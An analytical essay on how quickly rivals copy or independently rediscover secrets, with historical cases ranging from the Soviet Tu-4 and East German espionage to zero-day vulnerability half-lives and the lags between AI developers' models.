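Much of the aircraft was new to Soviet industry. According to Warfare History Network, the Soviets had to reproduce unfamiliar alloys and convert the thickness of the aluminium from imperial to metric units. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.59 millimetres. If the nearest metric sizes are 1.5 and 2 millimetres, the first makes the part weaker and the second makes it 26 percent heavier, so somebody has to decide which is safe for each part. The Soviets redesigned the defensive gun system around their own 23-millimetre cannon rather than copying it exactly, and used a Soviet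 engine from a family that began with an American design they had built under licence in the 1930s.

The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing had needed about 25 months from the order for its first B-29 prototypes to their first flight, so the Soviets copied the aircraft hardly any faster than Boeing had created it. They might have needed much longer to develop an equally advanced bomber themselves. The Tu-4 entered service in 1949, about five years after the B-29's first combat mission in June 1944. By then, the American air force was already flying a larger successor to the B-29.

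The Soviet Union copied the American Sidewinder missile within about two years of China capturing one. The Sidewinder, which steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, entered American service in 1956. Taiwanese pilots fired some at Chinese fighters in September 1958. According to the usual account, one hit a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the aircraft flew home with the missile lodged in it. China eventually gave the Soviet Union a captured missile, and the Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in about 1960. The American lead therefore lasted about four years, and roughly half of that time had passed before the Soviets had a missile to examine.

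The main new parts of the Sidewinder that Soviet engineers had to reproduce were the heat-sensing head, which uses a spinning mirror to find the direction of the target, and small wheels on the fins that stop the missile from rolling. Both were clever, but an engineer could understand them by looking inside. The missile is commonly said to have had fewer than two dozen moving parts and electronics about as complicated as a household radio's. The Soviets were also already making air-to-air missiles. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared studying the Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction.

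### Jet engines and stealth aircraft

Early jet engines were fairly quick to copy too. Britain sold the Soviet Union some Rolls-Royce Nene engines in 1946, and Soviet factories were producing a copy for the MiG-15 fighter about two years later.

Modern fighter engines have been much harder to copy. Their turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of the metal. The blades survive because manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal with fine air channels inside, then coat it to keep out the heat. A rival that cuts a blade open can analyse the alloy and measure the channels, but it can't tell from the blade how the manufacturer controlled the cooling of the casting or how many blades were scrapped for each good one.

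China began developing its WS-10 fighter engine in the 1980s. It bought Russian Su-27 fighters in the early 1990s, which gave it a comparable engine to take apart. But Chinese fighters did not fly with the WS-10 in large numbers until about 2010. American fighters had used engines of this class since the mid-1970s.

Stealth aircraft are difficult to copy because their shape and special materials must reflect very little radar back to the sender, and a badly fitted panel can spoil the effect. The theory was never much of a secret. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published equations for the reflection of radar waves in 1962, and the American company Lockheed used them to design the F-117, which entered service in 1983. The Soviet Union never put a stealth aircraft into service.

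China had other sources besides the equations. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999, and Chinese agents reportedly bought pieces of the wreck. In 2016, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft. Prosecutors said the stolen files covered the F-22 and F-35 stealth fighters and a transport plane.

China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117 and about 12 years after the F-22, which is the closer match. China did not spend all of that time copying, because in 1983 it was poor and had more urgent needs. The gap is 18 years if counted from the 1999 F-117 wreck. How much the stolen data helped is also unclear, because the J-20 first flew little more than two years after Su Bin's conspiracy began in October 2008, and its designers must have settled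 its shape earlier.

### Are weapons getting harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons gave latecomers an advantage around 1900 but now saves them little time or money. As weapons become more complex, more small problems appear, and a copier needs engineers and equipment much like the original maker's to solve them. Gilli and Gilli think this effect is strong enough to cancel out the help that copiers get from globalisation and better communications. Their argument contradicts many scholars of international relations, who have assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it.

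Their older case is the naval race between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915. In December 1906, Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with many more heavy guns than its predecessors. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, 34 months later, but it had piston engines instead of turbines. Their modern case is China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

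Combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways components can interfere with each other grows even faster. Among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 components make about 125,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. The components in most of those pairs are nowhere near each other, so 45 billion greatly exaggerates the problem, but it shows why testing a modern aircraft takes so long.

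Software also makes weapons harder to copy. The F-4 fighter, first flown in 1958, had about 1,000 lines of code, while modern fighters have millions. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a fairly low error rate. At that rate, the F-4 would have had about six defects, and a million lines would have 5,900, any of which might endanger a mission. A copier that steals the code gets the corrections too, but it has to write new code wherever its own radar or engine differs from the original.

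A copy can also work almost every time and still not be reliable enough to use. Gilli and Gilli say in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable for the engine of a single-engined fighter such as the F-35. If that means one failure in a thousand flights, 100 aircraft each flying 200 times a year would have 20 engine failures a year. As of 2019, they judged China to be behind in engines, stealth and aerospace software.

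Robert Farley, a political scientist, objects in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments restrict exports of military technology and enforce intellectual property law. Such rules would hardly be necessary if complexity alone kept rivals behind, and they may explain some of China's lag. This is a fair point, but export controls largely cover components and machines, and the need to control those supports Gilli and Gilli's view that drawings are not enough. Farley also says that Gilli and Gilli pay too little attention to the arms trade. A country that buys a weapon usually gets training and spare parts with it, and can learn more from these than from a wreck or a stolen file.

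China's recent progress is a more serious challenge. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes a 2021 Pentagon report that placed China at or near the frontier in many technologies. J-20s with Chinese engines also appeared in public in 2021. In December 2024, onlookers filmed two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft in flight. In May 2025, Pakistan claimed that its Chinese-made fighters had shot down Indian aircraft. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece in The Spectator, then asserted that China had caught up with the West and even surpassed it.

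That claim goes further than the evidence. The outcome of an air battle depends on pilots, missiles and tactics as well as aircraft, and a video can't show how long an engine lasts or how well a fighter avoids detection by radar. But China has clearly advanced faster than a reader of Gilli and Gilli would have expected in 2019.

Their explanation of why copying is hard has held up better than their forecast. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2014 testimony, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing, together with foreign components and technology that it bought or stole. It adds that China's applied research was not yet good enough to build modern weapons, except in a few areas such as missiles. China seems to have caught up as its own industry improved, which one would expect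 if weak industry had been the obstacle.

### What the quick copies had in common

The number of parts is a poor guide to how long copying takes. The Tu-4 project covered about 105,000 parts and produced a flying aircraft in 23 months, whereas China spent over two decades on an engine, which has far fewer parts than a whole aircraft. Part counts are also hard to compare, because the figure of only hundreds of components for 1930s aircraft probably uses a different definition of a component than Tupolev's engineers did.

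Whether a stolen design or captured machine closes the gap depends heavily on how many of the parts the copier's suppliers can already make, or could make with small changes. The Soviets could divide the work of copying the B-29 among 900 factories and institutes because most of the individual tasks were within reach of somebody in Soviet industry. They could use their own engine and guns where copying would have been slow. China had no comparable substitute for a single-crystal turbine blade, and a missing part of that kind delays the whole engine.

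Tacit knowledge explains some of the same cases. None of the scientists Collins interviewed had managed to build a laser from documents alone, yet Tupolev copied the B-29 without help from Boeing. Tupolev's engineers had been building large aircraft for twenty years, so they already had most of the practical skill they needed. A foundry that has never cast a single-crystal blade has to develop the necessary skill through failed castings.

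Test facilities matter because some faults appear only in use. Soviet pilots could find out within minutes whether a K-13 missile followed its target, but an engine may run well for hundreds of hours before a blade cracks. If each new version needs a 1,000-hour test, ten versions need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of running day and night, plus time to redesign and rebuild. Several test stands would shorten this, but a stolen drawing would help only if it was complete enough to prevent some of the failures. Stealth designers similarly need special ranges to measure how much radar an aircraft reflects.

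Of these features, the supplier base seems to matter most to programmes that copy foreign weapons, but the ranking is uncertain. Only a handful of cases are well documented, and a country with strong suppliers usually also has skilled engineers and good test facilities, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

East Germany allows a much broader test because a nearly complete record of what its industrial spies sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that record to estimate how much this theft narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany.

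The Stasi, the East German security ministry, logged each item with its date, source and keywords. In a draft with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) count 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The median informant supplied four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of these concerned computers and electronics.

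They measured productivity as the part of output that labour and capital do not explain:

productivity growth = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

For example, if output per worker grows by 9 percent and capital per worker by 12 percent, productivity has grown by about 5 percent. They then tested whether the gap with West Germany narrowed more after the Stasi had received more information about a sector:

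change in gap over the next three years = ρ × stolen items + η × difference in patents − θ × current gap + sector effect + year effect

Items and patents are totals for the previous three years, per million euros of output. Patents stand in for each country's own research. The sector effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, and the year effect accounts for events that affected all of them. The draft's estimate of ρ is −0.049, so an extra 1.4 items per million euros (one standard deviation) narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points.

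The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked separately at information from informants already in place in 1970 and at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects, though the differences could be due to chance. They also found that the stolen information did not predict any significant narrowing of the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries. This is reassuring because those countries never received the information.

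Without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the published study. The draft's figures imply that East German productivity was about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989 and would have been about 30 percent without spying. That difference equals roughly nine years of East Germany's average productivity growth. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at about 10 billion euros a year.

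These figures are uncertain because reasonable changes in method can double the result. The draft implied a reduction of only about 6 percent and a gain of 4.6 billion euros.

Even on the higher estimate, East Germany stayed far behind. In electronics, the sector its spies targeted most, West German productivity was 376 percent higher in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. The draft estimates that without espionage the gap would have grown to 562 percent.

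Theft worked best where East Germany was already close to the West. An item of information had about twelve times as much effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the largest, where the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity and the histories of the Tu-4 and the WS-10.

A few items also seem to have mattered far more than the rest. Of the items the Stasi graded, it rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect. The grades are a rough guide, though, because low-graded items also appeared to help while those in the second-highest grade did not.

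East Germany found computer technology harder to copy over time. By 1970, its engineers had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered a chip and manufacturing information in 1988. Zeiss presented its own samples that September, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce them.

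### When theft replaces research

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Using the draft's figures, one standard deviation more information meant about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, roughly half the East German average. Glitz and Meyersson interpret this as theft crowding out domestic research. Engineers may instead have kept doing research but focused on adapting Western products, which produced little that was new enough to patent.

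Meyersson told the journal *Science*, in an article reposted by OODA Loop, that industrial espionage is "a way to keep up" but no way to become a world leader. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, considers its programme ultimately a failure because easy access to secrets discouraged investment in research. Both views can be right, since stolen technology can raise productivity for years while leaving a country less able to develop or even copy the next generation. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), the Soviet Union's stolen technology also often led to dead ends.

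More recent thefts from American firms also seem to have helped the thieves less than one might expect. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known incidents, 80 percent of which were meant to benefit China. Revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years at firms that lost information, but not at firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully. Yet Chinese exports in the affected sectors showed no net gain over ten years.

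Kao and Tadepalli conclude that Chinese firms could not get the full benefit of what they stole. They also estimate that American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60 percent. That drop seems too large to blame on thefts from a few firms, so the sector figures may partly reflect other changes in those industries. Chinese firms may also have used the stolen technology to win customers at home, and those gains would not appear in export figures.

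## How often do rivals find a secret without stealing it?

Even if a company or government stopped every spy, silenced every employee and hid every product, a rival could still work out the secret for itself. Secrecy therefore can't last longer than the rival takes to do so.

The usual time to rediscovery is hard to measure because few people record failed searches. The evidence comes from lists of simultaneous inventions, one experiment in rediscovering the atomic bomb, secrets that governments later declassified, and counts of software flaws that several people found separately.

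### Inventions made more than once

Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, discusses both cases and others like them.

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) contains the best-known list of inventions and discoveries that several people made at roughly the same time, with 148 entries. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any particular inventor. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, they name six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and ask whether this was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

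The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. A secret could therefore last a long time if rivals have the knowledge and tools to find it but no reason to look.

Many of the listed cases are only loosely the same invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the list treats different inventions of the same general kind as one invention. Ogburn and Thomas count five inventors of the steamboat, among them Jouffroy, who ran one in France in 1783, and Fulton, who began his service in New York in 1807. These were different boats 24 years apart, and Fulton could learn from the earlier ones. Similarly, *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count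 of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, but a rival that wanted to sell lamps in 1880 needed a bulb that was cheap and lasted, and most of the 23 had not made one.

The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that chance alone would produce many duplicates. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally easy discoveries at random. On average, 264 of the discoveries will be made by two or more people, 368 by one person, and 368 by nobody. Someone who collected only the 264 duplicates might conclude that discoveries were inevitable, although more than a third of the 1,000 were never made.

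The lists show that independent rediscovery is common, but they cannot show how likely a rival is to find a particular secret or how long that will take.

### Three physicists design a bomb

In 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could design a credible atomic bomb without classified information. "Nth country" was the usual term for whichever state might get the bomb next.

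The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. They began working on the design half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn later left. None of them knew much about weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion, according to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967).

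The physicists could use any unclassified source, which gave them two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. They could also ask for computing help and for tests. A committee of senior Livermore staff stood in for the other specialists that a real programme would employ. When the physicists wanted to test a component, they described the test in writing, and the committee wrote back with a result. The National Security Archive (2025) explains in its account of the declassified papers that it all had to be in writing because a raised eyebrow might have told the physicists they were on the right track.

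The physicists had their first complete design in December 1965, after 19 months, and submitted the final one in September 1966. The committee tested it hypothetically in April 1967. The experiment took three person-years.

The designers wrote that they could have submitted a uranium gun design much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because they found it the more interesting problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, Eby and Germain, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about scientific appeal. The designers also kept underestimating how long their last calculations would take, and would have submitted an earlier version if they had known.

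How well the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Dobson later recalled being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. Eby and Germain calculated different values for some of the designers' numbers and thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. The Nuclear Museum treats the results as unknown because much of the report is censored. But Frank, who edited the report, told officials at later briefings that the experiment had succeeded. The bomb probably would have exploded, though perhaps not with the force its designers expected.

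The three physicists were told to assume that any material could be made into any shape, and they did not have to build anything or produce plutonium. A reactor and processing plants to make enough plutonium for perhaps five to ten bombs a year would have cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Work of this kind had taken the Soviet Union most of its four years.

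Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They were unusually able, too. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to believe that by the 1960s keeping the design secret could have held back a determined state for more than a few years.

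### Two codebreaking secrets that held

Cryptography offers two cases in which a government agency kept a technique secret successfully but outsiders found it anyway.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key that decodes it. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle, but he did not know how to make one. In November 1973, his colleague Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, worked out a practical method in an evening. Malcolm Williamson found another early the next year.

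GCHQ kept all of this secret. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the system now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently begun work on the same problem in 1974. GCHQ did not acknowledge its discoveries until December 1997.

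The public learned of GCHQ's work almost 28 years after Ellis's discovery, but Cocks was only 41 months ahead of the three inventors of RSA. Diffie heard rumours of the work only years after he and Hellman had published, and no evidence has emerged that any of the outsiders had help. Schmookler's objection does not apply here, because the outsiders' mathematics was nearly identical to GCHQ's.

The other technique, differential cryptanalysis, is a way of breaking ciphers. The attacker encodes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and learns about the key from how the coded versions differ. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ, already knew of it and wanted it kept quiet. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, rediscovered it and published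 it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed that IBM had already known of it.

That secret lasted about 16 years, even though the cipher contained a clue. IBM had chosen the cipher's substitution tables to resist the attack, and anyone could read those tables from 1975. Outsiders noticed the tables looked odd, but many suspected a deliberate weakness. Biham and Shamir later found that even small changes to the tables could make the cipher much easier to break.

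It is unclear why the attack stayed secret four or five times as long as the encryption method, but Merton's condition about attention may be part of the answer. As computer networks grew, many people had reason to want a way to share keys, while few researchers outside governments were trying to break modern ciphers in the 1970s. The two cases also cannot show how long such secrets usually last, because any technique that outsiders never rediscovered is probably still secret.

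### Counting rediscoveries of software flaws

Software flaws come closest to giving a measured rate of rediscovery, partly because it is much easier to tell whether two people have found the same flaw than whether they have invented the same steamboat. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw for which the software's maker has not released a fix, often because it does not know about the flaw. Spies and criminals use these flaws to break into computers, and someone who finds one can keep it secret or report it.

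For the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart obtained records from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. The records covered 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, from 2002 to 2016. Other people had found and disclosed the flaws behind 75 of them. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the group's stock of flaws in the median year and 0.87 percent in the median 90-day period.

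Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often different people reported the same serious flaw to a software maker. They found a higher rate of 12.7 percent overall:

| Software | Serious flaws | Reported by more than one party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | not given here | 14% |
| Android phone system | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | about 3.5% |

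These figures correct the first edition, from July 2017, which put the rate at 15 to 20 percent. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or several reports from the same person. They then checked the Chrome records by hand.

The two studies differ partly because they cover different flaws. BUSBY looked for flaws it could exploit and keep, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such researchers look in different places and use different methods than people who report the flaws they find. Many of those who report flaws use similar tools on the same popular programs. Herr and colleagues count a flaw as rediscovered when two parties find it with the same automatic testing tool. This is reasonable, since an attacker could use that tool too, but it probably makes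 their rate too high for secrets that take unusual skill to find.

The studies also count different events. RAND's figure includes only discoveries that somebody made public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about foreign states and criminals, who would keep such a discovery to themselves. RAND's figure therefore probably underestimates how often rivals know about a flaw. Herr and colleagues also miss some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public.

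Neither study had access to a government's stock of flaws. Herr and colleagues mention a small sample from one such stock, exposed when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools attributed to the NSA. Someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak (20 percent), but five flaws are far too few to support an estimate, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample is also small and possibly unrepresentative.

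### From an annual chance to a half-life

An annual rate of rediscovery is easier to interpret as a half-life, the time after which rivals will have found half of a large set of secrets. If the chance of rediscovery is p every year, the share of secrets still safe after t years is (1 − p)^t. Setting this equal to one half gives:

half-life = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − p))

| Annual chance of rediscovery | Basis | Half-life in years |
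| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart's median year | 11.8 |
| 10.8% | Chrome | 6.1 |
| 12.7% | All the software in Herr and colleagues | 5.1 |
| 15% | Low end of their withdrawn first estimate | 4.3 |
| 21.9% | Android | 2.8 |

Ablon and Bogart also used RAND's data to estimate directly how long flaws survived, and found a median of 5.07 years. That does not fit the figure of almost 12 years. By the formula, that median corresponds to an annual chance of about 13 percent, almost the same as the rate in Herr and colleagues.

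The two RAND figures differ because they come from different calculations. The 5.7 percent is the median of yearly rates that varied widely, so it gives little weight to years in which outsiders found many flaws. The survival estimate leaves out flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and flaws in products that nobody maintained any more. Outsiders were not known to have found any of these, so leaving them out makes secrets look shorter-lived. The half-life of BUSBY's flaws was probably between 5 and 12 years.

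The half-lives from Herr and colleagues need even more caution. They describe their rediscovery rates as annual, but they could observe a rediscovery only between the first report of a flaw and its public fix. If that period was usually much shorter than a year, the true annual rates could be higher.

### Several rivals at once

The more rivals search for a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to find it. If n rivals search independently and each has an annual chance p of success, the chance that at least one finds the secret within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the secret's half-life is n times shorter than with one rival. For example, five rivals with a 5.7 percent chance each have a combined chance of 25 percent a year, which cuts the half-life from 11.8 years to 2.4. The rates from the software studies already include everyone who was looking, so they should not be adjusted again for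 the number of rivals.

Leaks can be treated as one more rival that might find the secret. If leaks alone would give a secret a half-life of two years, and rediscovery alone would give it four, the two together give it 1.3 years (1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4)). Preventing every leak would triple the half-life to four years, the most any precaution could achieve. If rediscovery alone would give a half-life of 20 years, preventing every leak would extend the half-life from 1.8 years to 20. Guarding a secret therefore helps most when rivals are unlikely to find it themselves.

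In practice, rivals seldom search independently. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy the same equipment, so they tend to try the same ideas and miss the same ones. If the five rivals searched in exactly the same way, they would all find the secret together or not at all, and the half-life would still be 11.8 years. If their searches partly overlapped, it would be between 2.4 and 11.8 years, but once one rival had found the secret, the others would probably find it soon after.

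The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unnoticed for years before a researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. If each had been searching independently, with a 50 percent chance of finding it in any two-year period, the chance of the second finding it within a week of the first would have been under 1 percent. A shared cause, such as new attention to that kind of software, seems more likely than luck. Shared ideas and tools may also help explain why several AI companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within a short time of each other.

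The same overlap exists between the holder and its rivals. When the holder makes a discovery, the necessary knowledge and tools probably exist elsewhere too, so the risk of rediscovery may be highest at the start. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries of vulnerabilities came within a month of the first report, although this is partly because fixes soon made further rediscoveries impossible to observe.

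Some secrets are also harder to rediscover than others, which makes the simple formula misleading even if each secret's own risk never changes. Suppose a state holds 100 secrets. Half are easy, with a 20 percent chance of rediscovery each year, and half are hard, with a 1 percent chance. Rivals will find about 10.5 in the first year, which gives a half-life of 6.2 years under the formula. But because rivals tend to find the easy secrets first, they take just over ten years to find half of the total. By then, about nine in ten of the remaining secrets are hard ones, and most of those will probably last for decades.

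## How quickly have AI developers' advances reached their rivals?

During 2026, the best AI models that anyone can download trailed the best models from the leading American companies by about three to ten months, depending on the test. The leading companies have matched one another faster, sometimes within weeks. These figures compare finished models. There is much less evidence on how soon rivals learn of a new method or how long they take to make it work, and either delay can differ greatly from the gap between the models.

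An AI developer has two main things to protect, its algorithmic insights and its model weights. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, and they can leak in a conversation. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model, so a rival that stole it would have the model's capabilities almost at once, without learning how to build one.

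### Hearing about a method

*How useful is the information you get* (2026), a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives one of the few estimates of how much insiders know before everyone else. Buck compares taking a job at a leading AI company, where he could see its private information, with owning a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise learn some months later. He guesses that the job would inform him about as well as a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. Staff at AI companies gave him similar answers, but he did not survey them systematically.

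This is weak evidence about leaks. Buck talks to employees of AI companies all the time, and some have told him things that seemed to be important commercial secrets, so most outsiders are probably further behind than he is. He also judges inside knowledge by how much it helps make AI safe, and he ranks algorithms and model design as the least important kind for that purpose, although a competitor might want them most.

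Buck's guess of 2.5 months could be right even if secrets take much longer than that to leak, because the crystal ball would show him news from every company, while the job would mostly show him secrets from one. Suppose that company's secrets make up a quarter of what he wants to know, and each takes ten months to come out. The job then gives him ten months' worth of a quarter of the news, which is about as much as 2.5 months' worth of all of it.

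The cases that Buck and Anders mention vary widely. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. By contrast, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before their competitor DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Buck and Anders do not say whether people at OpenAI and Anthropic heard about the laws or worked them out themselves.

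Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew the method behind its first reasoning model. Because companies can make such mistakes, their own estimates of how long their secrets lasted may be wrong.

### Making the method work

Reasoning models are the best-documented case of rivals reproducing an AI method. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and other developers released their own within months.

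| Date | Event | Months since the first rumours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Rumours spread of an OpenAI project called Q* | 0 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 10 |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 | 14 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 |

DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, which was released in September 2024. OpenAI's lead was longer than this, because it must have had a working model before the release. The lead was probably shorter than the 14 months between November 2023 and R1's release, because whatever OpenAI had in November 2023 is unlikely to have been as good as the finished o1-preview.

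The imitation time is even less certain, since it depends on when DeepSeek started. If it began after seeing o1-preview, it took at most 4.3 months. If the rumours prompted it to start earlier, it may have taken over a year.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a much shorter figure based on hearsay. Its author had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model more than five months after o1-preview. If the story is true, release dates suggest that reproducing the method took about twelve times as long as it did. However, a two-week experiment may have been far from a product that customers could use.

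DeepSeek could also add reasoning to a large model it already had. According to Epoch AI, R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times as many. Matching GPT-4 took much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, more than a year passed before a downloadable model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, replicated GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 had taken roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a lack of money and hardware probably delayed rivals as much as a lack of knowledge did.

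DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperformed its competitors in a contest in late 2020. DeepMind at first disclosed only an outline of the design. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team published its paper on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2.

The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's shape directly from sets of related protein sequences, and they knew some of the kinds of components it used. They did not know its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Their copy scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, about twice as far from a perfect score as the original's 90.2 percent. It used less computing power, roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ operations against 3 × 10²¹, but Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold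 2 was still the more efficient design.

The team therefore took seven months to come close to matching AlphaFold 2. Nobody can say how long it would have needed to match it without DeepMind's paper, because the paper was published before the team had done so.

Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can lead other developers to copy it quickly, because they learn that it is possible and put more effort into it. That would explain why several reasoning models appeared so soon after o1. But copying still takes trial and error. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they received their competitors' methods ready to use, most of those experiments would presumably be unnecessary.

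### How far behind the copies are

Most research on AI lags compares the best model overall with the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. Epoch AI makes this comparison with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. It found that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. In a later analysis, it found an average lag of four months from January to late May 2026.

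To measure how far open-weight models lag, Epoch AI takes the best one available each day and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of comparisons that allow for random variation in the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag in 2026 rises from four months to six.

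GPT-5 kept OpenAI ahead of open-weight models for even longer than six months. It scored 150.0 on the index when it came out in August 2025. An open-weight model first passed that score 8.4 months later, in April 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Epoch AI's method gives only five months, because it counts back from Kimi K2.6's release to the last day before somebody released a better model. Google released one, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, and it scored 153.5.

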